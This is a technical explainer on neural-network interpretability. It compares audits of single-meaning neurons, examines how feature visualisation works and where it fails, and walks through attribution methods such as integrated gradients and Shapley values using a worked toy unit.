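| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons whose short automatic description accounted for over half the variance in activation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons judged to have one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles judged to have one main job | About 90% |

The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different things, an objection thezvi also raises. They come from different models, and one counts neurons while the other counts poles. Even for GPT-2 XL alone, the criteria differ. The "iy" neuron has one main job by the essay's standard. But the description "the letters iy" doesn't predict the neuron's response to "do it yourself", so the neuron could fail the 2023 test if responses like this made up enough of its activity. A neuron could also have failed in 2023 because GPT-4 described it badly.

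Cammarata explains in a long footnote that the new numbers are imprecise, because the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds, more weakly, to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool had missed because it used only the preceding text. For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures nearer 97%, but these were small samples. He kept an overall figure in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

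He calls the language-model audits preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper that will also cover much larger models such as Kimi K3. Until other researchers can apply the same criteria to the same neurons, nobody can say how often they would agree with him. Agreement can't be assumed, since one annotator in the BERT study found almost three times as many patterns as another.

### Objections

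According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The "iy" neuron shows why this is hard to settle. Each link in its chain of meanings is reasonable, but such links can connect almost anything. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, and explains that they all come from Italy. The explanation is satisfying even though no such neuron exists. Defending recursive generalisation therefore requires the training record as well as a theme, to show that the neuron acquired its meanings in the order the explanation implies.

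Nanda also worries that several neurons firing together may mean something that none of them means alone, even if each has a clear meaning. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks some people have taken his claims too far and does not regard the news as a full solution.

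The same summary reports two harsher verdicts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and says that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. His figure is compatible with the 90%, because researchers can know that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* without knowing how the network computes that response or what later layers do with it, and Hilton's standard appears to include both. "Hunch" is fair for the claim that all networks work this way, but too dismissive of 4e:55, where the new reading explains images that the old one did not.

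Other researchers have begun to produce evidence on the wider claim. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, second networks that imitate one layer of a model while using only a few features at a time. Many of their features match single neurons. For these features, the neuron's activation alone predicted when the feature was active, with a median score of at least 0.977, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, a method that can separate mixtures should seldom return the neurons themselves. However, the match is looser for weak activations. In one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B, when such a feature was the most active, its neuron typically ranked about 12th, but when the feature ranked 32nd, its neuron ranked about 250th.

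*Sparse Transformer* (2026) sets up a more direct test of superposition than earlier ones, which used toy models whose features the experimenters had defined. Its features are learned from ordinary text by a layer of 8,192 neurons, only a few of which can be active at once. A second, dense layer of 1,024 neurons then learns to reproduce what the first layer does. The experimenters can inspect both layers to see which of the original neurons each dense neuron combines. Superposition predicts that the combined neurons will be unrelated, whereas Cammarata's account predicts that they will be related.

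In a demonstration from the essay, Cammarata asked Qwen3-32B a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing 18 neurons associated with the film made the model answer "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. In an independent study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tried similar interventions on three smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those they have for a simpler question, such as who the main character of the film is. The models then began with the answer to the simpler question in 26 of 32 cases. Doing the same with random neurons never had this effect.

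The basic result therefore holds up in other models, but it is weaker evidence about the particular neurons than one might assume. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two smaller groups with no neurons in common could each change it too. In another experiment, on capital cities, Yavuz found that setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference. The model depended on those neurons, but there was no sign that they carried any information about the city in question. These experiments did not test the V shape or the audits.

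### Is the V a discovery?

People have made at least one mistake about 4e:55. Either the observers of 2020 missed a meaning that was there, or Cammarata's V reading is a theme that appeals to people but doesn't explain the neuron's responses. People now see the V easily, but that doesn't help settle the question, because a label can seem plausible and still misdescribe what the neuron responds to.

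The description of what the neuron detects is also less settled than the headlines suggest, because accounts of the essay mention V shapes, pointed objects and poses, which do not always cover the same images. A dobermann, for example, did not activate the neuron. Many people would call its long, wedge-shaped head pointed, so this result could count against "pointed" but still fit a narrower sense of "V". A complete description would also have to cover the cat legs in the 2020 paper, which are less obviously V-shaped than the faces. HeadTopics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This could mean that cats and cars activate the neuron only because of their shape, or that being a cat or a car also contributes to the activation.

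Researchers could separate these readings with new images, provided that they choose them, and write down what each reading predicts, before they look at any activations:

| New image | Only the V matters | Only cats and cars matter | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice of pizza | High | Low | Intermediate |
| Round-faced cat with folded ears | Low | High | Intermediate |
| Round-nosed car seen head-on | Low | High | Intermediate |
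| Dinner plate | Low | Low | Low |

The pool table and the bullet train already resemble the slice of pizza. How strongly they support the V explanation depends on how Cammarata found them. If he predicted that they would activate the neuron, they are successful tests. If he found them among images that activated it, they are part of what the V has to explain, and he could have missed V-shaped objects that don't activate the neuron. The prediction about round-faced cats matters at least as much, because testing it could show that the neuron doesn't need a V to activate.

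Researchers have already made suitable images for other purposes. dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that a team led by Biyu He at New York University tested more than 200 networks on plain black silhouettes and on textures without any outline. When the team filled the outline of a cat or a butterfly with small crosses, people still recognised the animal, but most of the networks gave answers such as "crossword puzzle" or "chain mail". Such heavy dependence on local detail suggests another reading of 4e:55, that it might respond to any two edges that meet at a point, however small, and not to the shape of the whole object. Testing it on a large silhouette of a V and on a round object covered in tiny Vs would distinguish the two readings.

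Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar puzzle. In 2020 Pinglei Bao, Doris Tsao and colleagues at Caltech described cells in the monkey brain that responded to spiders, helicopters and chairs, according to ScienceBlog's *Faces, Bodies, Spiders, and Radios*. The objects seemed to have only thin protrusions in common, and round, smooth objects such as faces produced almost no activity. Bao showed the monkeys thousands of objects and then described the shared property mathematically instead of relying on the word "spiky". A similar measure of how V-shaped an image is would prevent the argument about dobermanns, because it would give a prediction for every image in advance.

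Even so, the test could only decide between explanations that somebody had already thought of. Binxu Wang, a neuroscientist at Harvard, warns in *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can mislead, because researchers choose test images according to their own visual intuitions. Adding a large random sample of photographs would help, since some might activate 4e:55 for reasons unrelated to cats or Vs. To learn whether InceptionV1 relies on 4e:55 to recognise cats, researchers would have to switch the neuron off and see whether the cat score falls.

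## Synthesising an input that excites a unit

Feature visualisation constructs a new input that excites a unit. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes it in whatever way raises the unit's activation. Researchers can therefore study a neuron like 4e:55 without relying on pictures that somebody has thought of or on the top examples from an existing collection. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues proposed the method in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* popularised it in 2017.

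The program looks for an input *x*\* that satisfies

*x*\* = argmax [*a*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)].

*a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the input *x*, and "argmax" means the input that maximises the expression in brackets. *R*(*x*) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural in some respect, for instance as it fills with speckle, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight.

Gradient ascent finds this input by computing the gradient of the bracketed expression with respect to the current image, adding a small multiple of it to the image, and repeating. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the image changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 steps for every image. They point out that such a search aims only for a local maximum, an image that no small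 change would improve, even if a very different image would do better. Starting from different noise can therefore produce a different image.

When the unit is an output, researchers have to choose which number to maximise. An image classifier computes a raw score for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, a cat score of 4 and a dog score of 0 give "cat" a probability of 98%, but so do a cat score of 0 and a dog score of −4. Maximising the probability could therefore produce an image with nothing cat-like in it, as long as it looked even less like a dog. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the raw score for this reason.

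### Beyond the range of natural inputs

In the invented unit, max(0, 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1), the values for a pointed outline (*p*) and fur (*f*) were always 0 or 1. Suppose the program can set each of them anywhere between 0 and 10, where 10 means ten times as strong as in any photograph. The highest activation is then 2 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 21, compared with 1.2 for a furry cat, the best natural input. The image that produces it has both values at 10, although fur contributes only a tenth as much as the outline. Someone who saw this image without knowing the formula could easily conclude that the two matter equally.

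The picture also depends on when the search stops. Each step raises the outline *p* ten times as much as the fur *f*, because their gradients are 2 and 0.2. If the noise starts at *p* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.5, the outline reaches its limit of 10 when the fur has reached only 1.44. Stopping there produces a huge outline with a little fur, though further steps would bring the fur to its maximum too. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows images in one figure from the stopping points that looked best, which ranged from 6 to 512 steps, and notes that there is no principled way to choose.

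In real models too, optimised inputs can excite a unit more than natural inputs do. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, a synthesised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective area to about four times its value for a photograph of a face. The paper warns that this does not mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

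### Making the image readable

Without a penalty or some other constraint, the images from real networks are usually unreadable. *Feature Visualization* describes them as full of noise and fine repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but mean nothing to people. These patterns arise partly because many of the network's layers skip positions or merge several into one, which leaves a fine grid in the gradient. They also seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them.

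A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty therefore favours smooth areas over speckle. But fur also consists of many small differences in brightness, so the penalty could remove the fur from an image made for a true fur detector.

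Other penalties keep all the values small. If *R* is *p*² + *f*² and *λ* is 0.5, the best image for the invented unit has *p* = 2 and *f* = 0.2, with an activation of 3.04. This image is more informative than the one at the limit, because its outline and fur are in the same ratio as the unit's weights. The strength of the penalty still matters, because if *λ* were slightly more than twice as large, the best image would be blank.

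With random shifts, the program instead moves, resizes or rotates the image slightly before each step, so a pattern keeps growing only if it excites the unit despite these changes. Moving a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels by one pixel swaps the light and dark pixels, but leaves a cat's outline looking almost the same. The recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, changes its size by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and then shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) combined shifts of 26 pixels with penalties on total variation and on large values, and found that images for output classes stayed broadly stable when the penalties' strength varied. However, output classes are an easy case because the viewer already knows what the image should show.

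The Fourier parameterisation describes the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, and the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels. At each step, the program converts the waves into an image, shifts it at random, computes the activation and uses the gradient to update the waves. The benefit comes from rescaling the waves so that each step changes the broad ones more than the fine ones, in line with their strength in photographs. Without rescaling, the conversion would make no difference, since it only expresses the same image in other coordinates. *Feature Visualization* reports that the rescaled version produced better images sooner, but leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to a different maximum. Zhu and Cangelosi describe a stricter version from 2023, by Thomas Fel and colleagues, which fixes the strength of each wave at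 its value in natural images and lets the program adjust only how the waves line up.

A generative prior is the strongest constraint. It is a second network trained to produce realistic pictures, and the program searches only among those it can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what from the prior.

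### What comes from the network and what from the prior

Suppose the second network was trained only on images of cats and snails, so it can generate furry animals with pointed outlines and hairless animals without them, but nothing in between. Its best image for the invented unit is then a furry cat.

| Constraint on the search | *p* | *f* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value above 10 | 10 | 10 | 21 |
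| Penalty of 0.5 × (*p*² + *f*²) | 2 | 0.2 | 3.04 |
| Generative prior trained on cats and snails | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

All three images have a pointed outline because the unit responds strongly to pointed outlines. The amount of fur depends mostly on the constraint. The generative prior would add fur even if fur suppressed the unit. If the weight for fur were −0.2 instead of 0.2, a furry cat would give 0.8 and a snail 0, so the best available image would still be a furry cat.

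A researcher who does not know the formula can repeat the search under several constraints and see what the images have in common. This is only a partial safeguard, because the images can also share a detail that all the constraints favour. *Feature Visualization* separated dog's heads from fur by searching for several images that differ from one another, but it warns that this added constraint can itself introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

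The main argument for synthesis, made in *Feature Visualization*, is that it can separate what excites a unit from what merely accompanies it in photographs. The image made with the simple penalty supports this. Its strong outline and faint fur suggest the right description, which nobody could have inferred from a collection where every pointed outline comes with fur. The generative prior, however, restores the correlation between outline and fur, so constraints that make an image look more natural can also make it less informative.

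### What people learn from the images

If synthesised images isolate the causes of a unit's response, people who study them should predict that response well. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on channels of InceptionV1. In the main version, participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. The references were either all synthesised or all photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom.

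| Experiment | Reference images | Correct with synthesised images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Second, 23 people | Nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 people | One strongest | About 65% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images did little better than chance, so the synthesised images helped. But photographs helped more, and participants who answered correctly did so about 3.7 seconds faster with them. People who had worked with such networks did no better than laypeople. It also mattered little whether the channels were selected as especially interpretable or drawn at random, which eases the worry that published images are unusually clear. Opinions of the synthesised images varied widely, and a few participants found them exhausting to interpret. For the hardest channels,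 Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised that anyone found the right answer.

One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to account for a network's behaviour on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but the task has another weakness, because a wrong description can produce the right answer. Someone who sees nine furry cats and decides that the invented unit detects fur will still choose a cat over a snail. Some of the advantage of photographs could therefore come from the same correlations that make top examples misleading.

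Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, devised a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For the invented unit, someone who thought it responded to fur would choose the copy that left the cat's coat visible, while someone who knew it responded to the outline would choose the copy that left the ears visible.

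Fifty crowd workers saw each type of reference image. They chose correctly in about 67% of trials with synthesised images, and in 66–67% with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs with everything but the most important patch blurred. Participants with no reference images still chose correctly in 60% of trials. Two simple rules that used no information about the channel reached 63%: choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible, and choosing the copy where the square hid the less varied area. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1–6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

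The advantage of photographs disappeared, as one would expect if it had come partly from correlations. But the synthesised images did not gain an advantage either, although they were supposed to answer this kind of question. The test may have been too crude to reveal one, since a large square can cover both an outline and the fur beside it. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the square's fixed size and shape limited the test's precision. People did well on one channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black together, but for most channels they did only slightly better than chance.

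InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that newer models would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more neurons, so it should need less superposition, and models trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the earlier two-photograph test on nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million adjustable weights, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

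With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model, and the newest models did slightly worse than InceptionV1. Photographs helped more than synthesised images for every model on which the researchers tried both, even one whose adversarial training made its synthesised images easier to read. The 80% figure is generous, because scores dropped sharply when the two photographs had less extreme activations.

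Scores for synthesised images tended to be lower for more accurate models. This may be partly because researchers had developed most of the synthesis settings on InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the pressure for diversity to each model, but not all the other settings. They synthesised no images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because one step of the existing method seemed hard to justify.

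The same problem affects comparisons between types of network. Zhu and Cangelosi synthesised images for a vision transformer and three convolutional networks, an older type. The transformer's images were more diffuse, which they attribute to how it combines information from the whole picture. The difference could also arise if the synthesis method suits convolutional networks better.

### Comparing synthesised images with photographs, layer by layer

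Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can build it so that its feature visualisations are unrelated to its behaviour on natural images. They also tested an unmodified network. If a synthesised cat shows what the network responds to in cats, it should excite many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, not only the "cat" output.

For the check, they drew ten classes at random and synthesised ten images for each class's output in InceptionV1. They used outputs because we know in advance what an output for "cat" should respond to. In each layer, they compared the activations for three kinds of pairs: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthesised image of the same class. To compare two images, they ranked the layer's activations for each one and computed the correlation between the rankings. They used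 a sample because comparing every possible pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

They then rescale the results so that 1 is the average similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is that of two photographs of different classes. Suppose the correlations in some layer are 0.30 for the same class, 0.10 for different classes and 0.15 for a photograph and a synthesised image. The synthesised images then score (0.15 − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.25.

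The score was close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network. In those layers, a synthesised cat was no more similar to a photograph of a cat than a photograph of a pizza was. The score rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

Some of this difference may be harmless. Early layers respond to edges and textures, so a synthesised image could differ there because its textures are unusual, even if it shows the right object. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for the earliest layers, but argue that it cannot excuse the low scores in the middle of the network, where units are supposed to respond to parts of objects. The comparison also counts the same feature in a different place as a difference, but this applies equally to two photographs of cats, so it cannot explain why the synthesised images score lower.

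Synthesised images might also score badly because the network has never seen anything like them. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used two sets of unfamiliar photographs, one containing only objects outside the network's classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same kind of object from these sets were still much more similar to each other than a synthesised image was to a photograph of its class. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore isn't enough to explain the result, though the researchers concede that synthesised images may be far more unusual than any of those photographs.

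Experiments with another kind of optimised image support the same conclusion. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes sparse changes to a white canvas that made a model treat it as similar to a target, although people could see no resemblance. When the researchers gradually blended such an image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered. This suggests that the nearly blank image was not a faint version of the photograph, because blending a faint version should not have lowered the similarity.

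Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their check supports this for the intermediate steps in the network they tested, but it does not show that the descriptions people take from the images are wrong. For example, all four of Zhu and Cangelosi's networks produced images with red and black spots for "ladybird". The spots could still affect how the networks respond to photographs, even if the networks process the synthesised images through unusual intermediate steps.

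An image can also mislead despite passing the check. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responds only to grass but its synthesised image shows a realistic cow in a field, the image will excite the same units as the photographs do. Top examples would mislead in the same way, and they pass automatically because they are photographs.

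### What the highest and lowest points can reveal

The check covers one recipe and one network. Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether any method of this kind could be guaranteed to work. Under their practical definition, someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its activation for a new input.

Their theorem treats a unit as a function that takes a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. It assumes the optimisation works perfectly, so the observer receives the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activations, *a*max and *a*min. The observer may then use any rule to predict the activation for every other input.

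One rule requires no insight, which is to predict the midpoint between *a*min and *a*max every time. Its error can never be more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better, even if the observer knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. For any rule and any unit, there is a unit with the same visualisation for which the rule's error on some input is at least

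(*a*max − *a*min) / 2.

A simplified version of the invented unit shows why. Leave out fur and let the outline *p* vary from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). Now compare two units:

- *a*₁ = max(0, 2*p* − 1)
- *a*₂ = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2*p*)

Both units give 0 when there is no outline and 1 when the outline is fully visible, so an observer can see the same two images and the same two activations for each unit. But for a faint outline with *p* = 0.5, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the activation for that picture will be nearer the top or the bottom of the range, and any prediction will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two units.

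Stronger assumptions about the unit help less than one might expect:

| What the observer knows about the unit | Can the visualisation guarantee the exact activation? | Can it guarantee which end of the range is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a trained neural network | No | No |
| Its activation only rises, or only falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex, so its graph never bends downwards | No | No |
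| Its activation cannot change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear and has several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear and has one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Here "linear" means a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With one input, the graph is a straight line, and two points are enough to draw it. With two inputs, two points may not be enough. For example, the unit *a* = *p* detects outlines, and the unit *a* = 1 − *f* detects the absence of fur. Both can have a furry shape without an outline as their lowest point and a hairless shape with an outline as their highest, but for a furry cat with an outline, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The single-input exception has no practical value for image networks, whose inputs often contain about 150,000 numbers.

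Geirhos and colleagues point out that a penalty could make linear units predictable from their visualisations, for the same reason that the penalised image of the invented unit had outline and fur in the ratio of the weights. But real units are seldom linear over the whole range of images, so a penalty doesn't guarantee this in general.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a misleading counterpart exists for every unit it covers, but it does not establish how often training produces units that mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open, though they stress that their counterexamples are simple functions of a kind that training could easily produce. However, the error need only occur on some possible input, and most possible combinations of pixels look like noise that nobody would show to the network. The theorem is therefore compatible with the finding that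 people predict the responses of many units better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the argument also extends to top examples, so it gives no reason to prefer them to synthesised inputs.

It does suggest that simpler units should be easier to understand. To test this, the researchers took 84 units that people had already tried to interpret and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction during the first steps of the search. People did better on units whose gradient changed direction less (a correlation of −0.36). But their scores had almost no correlation (0.02) with a second measure, how far the whole search departed from a straight line. The researchers rightly call the evidence preliminary.

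### Better images and better tests

Despite these results, Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for suggesting hypotheses, though not for confirming them. They advise researchers to combine it with other methods, including top examples, as *Feature Visualization* did when it checked the description "fur texture" against photographs.

Newer methods try to improve the images. *VITAL* (2025) makes a synthesised image's activations inside the network resemble those of real photographs. Earlier attempts matched only summaries such as the average, which can be the same for very different activations. For example, the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 have the same average as 1, 1, 1 and 1. *VITAL* sorts both sets of activations and matches them in order, largest with largest and so on.

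In a study with 58 participants, people found the resulting images easier to understand than those of other methods. This is evidence that the images are more plausible, but more plausible images are not necessarily more faithful. *VITAL* notes that the field lacks agreed measures and that larger studies would be worthwhile.

The layer-by-layer check addresses faithfulness more directly, but it would be a weak test of this method. *VITAL* adjusts its images until their activations resemble those of photographs, so the images could score well without revealing anything more about what excites the unit. Asking people to predict the effect of covering parts of a photograph would be a fairer test, because they would have to use what they had learned from the images.

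## Marking the parts of an input that mattered

Top examples and synthesised images show what activates a unit in general. To find out why a network called a particular photograph a cat, researchers use attribution, which scores each part of one input for its contribution to one output. In a photograph, the parts are usually pixels or small regions, and software displays the scores as a heatmap, called a saliency map, over the picture. In a loan application, the parts might be the applicant's income and credit score.

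Each method defines "contribution" differently. In the formulas below, *F*(*x*) is the output for the input *x*, and *x*ᵢ is one part of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The example is again the invented unit max(0, 2*p* + 0.2*f* − 1), where *p* stands for a pointed outline and *f* for fur.

### Four ways to score a part

The simplest score is the size of the output's gradient for that part:

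score = |∂*F* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient to score pixels by comparing the network with a linear model, in which the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it for images very close to the one in question, and the gradient gives that function's weights. A small change to a high-scoring pixel would alter the output a lot.

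For the furry cat, the gradient is 2 for the outline and 0.2 for the fur. For the round-faced dog, it is 0 for both, because the dog's sum is −0.8 and a slight change to either feature would leave it below zero. But giving the dog a pointed outline would raise the activation to 1.2. The gradient also misses features whose effect has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is due entirely to *x*.

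Occlusion avoids both problems by making a large change. The experimenter covers a part of the input and records how far the output drops:

score = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x* with part *i* covered)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used occlusion, which means covering parts of a scene to find which ones mattered for classification. The result depends on how large the covered area is. *Grad-CAM* (2016) tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 the best compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one. Covering some parts of the picture raised the score for "tiger cat", possibly because those parts contained evidence for another class.

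For the furry cat, occlusion gives the outline a score of 1.2 and the fur 0.2. These scores add up to 1.4, more than the whole activation, because fur has no effect without an outline, so removing the outline also removes the fur's contribution. Occlusion can also give too little credit. If a photograph shows two cats, covering either one may leave the network's "cat" score unchanged, in which case both cats get occlusion scores near zero.

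Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, compares the input with a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information. For images this is often a black picture. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

score = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

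The scores always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. In the example where the output levels off, *x* therefore gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, because the path passes through the part where the output is still rising.

Shapley values come from the economics of sharing costs. The program starts at the baseline and switches the parts to their values in the input one at a time, crediting each part with the change in output that it causes. The order affects the credit, so the score is an average:

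score = average over all orders of [*F*(after switching *i*) − *F*(before switching *i*)]

If the outline comes first, it gets 1.0 and the fur gets 0.2. If the fur comes first, it gets 0 and the outline gets 1.2. The averages are 1.1 for the outline and 0.1 for the fur. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has too many orders to try them all, so programs sample them or treat groups of pixels as one part. Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 evaluations.

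Shapley values are also complete, but two complete methods can divide the total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline to the input, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and his co-authors, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

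### Choosing the baseline

The furry cat's scores depend heavily on the baseline. Starting from a blank picture, (0, 0), both features grow together, and at a fraction *t* of the way the unit's sum is 2.2*t* − 1. This is negative until *t* reaches about 0.455, so the gradients are zero up to that point. For the remaining 0.545 of the path, the gradients are 2 for the outline and 0.2 for the fur. The outline therefore gets 2 × 0.545 = 1.09 and the fur gets 0.2 × 0.545 = 0.11, which add up to 1.2.

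If the path starts from the front of a car, (1, 0), only the fur changes along it. The fur gets a score of 0.2 and the outline gets 0, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is 0 for the outline.

| Method | Outline | Fur | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 0.2 | Has no fixed meaning |
| Occlusion | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients, blank baseline | 1.09 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values, blank baseline | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
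| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, car baseline | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both sets of integrated gradients are correct. One explains why the cat activates the unit more than a blank picture does, and the other explains why it activates the unit more than a car does. But someone who saw only the scores from the car baseline could conclude that the unit detects fur and ignores outlines.

Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero. This helps, but more than one baseline can meet that condition, since the round-faced dog also gives the invented unit an activation of zero. With the dog as the baseline, the outline gets a score of 1.2 and the fur gets zero.

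SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, compares the input with a whole collection of inputs, usually the training data, and averages the results, so its scores depend on the collection as well as the model. If the collection is the cat, the car, the dog and the snail, the outline gets 0.575 and the fur 0.075. If the collection held only furry cats, both would get 0, because this cat would be no different from the others.

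A pixel that is black in the photograph doesn't differ from a black baseline, so integrated gradients give it a score of exactly zero, even if the network relies on its being black. The same applies to anything missing from both pictures, such as the wheels whose absence let a unit respond to cats.

Researchers have tried to settle such choices by listing properties that a good method should have. Sundararajan and his co-authors argued that the straight path is the only one that always gives equal credit to features with identical roles and values. However, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it offers new sets of properties that do identify the method. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025)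 replaces the straight line with other paths, and notes that these keep the other standard properties but may not give such features equal credit. None of these arguments determines the baseline, which depends on what the user wants to compare.

### Maps from untrained networks

Saliency maps often look convincing, with a bird or a dog highlighted against a dark background. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on anything the network has learned. They compared each map with one the same method produced for an untrained network with random weights. If the two look alike, the original map cannot show what the network learned in training.

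"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the layers until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps for the largest network, Inception v3. A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new pictures, so a map that reflects the real connection between pictures and labels should change.

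Besides the plain gradient and integrated gradients, they tested several variants:

- Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the value of the pixel.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the input.
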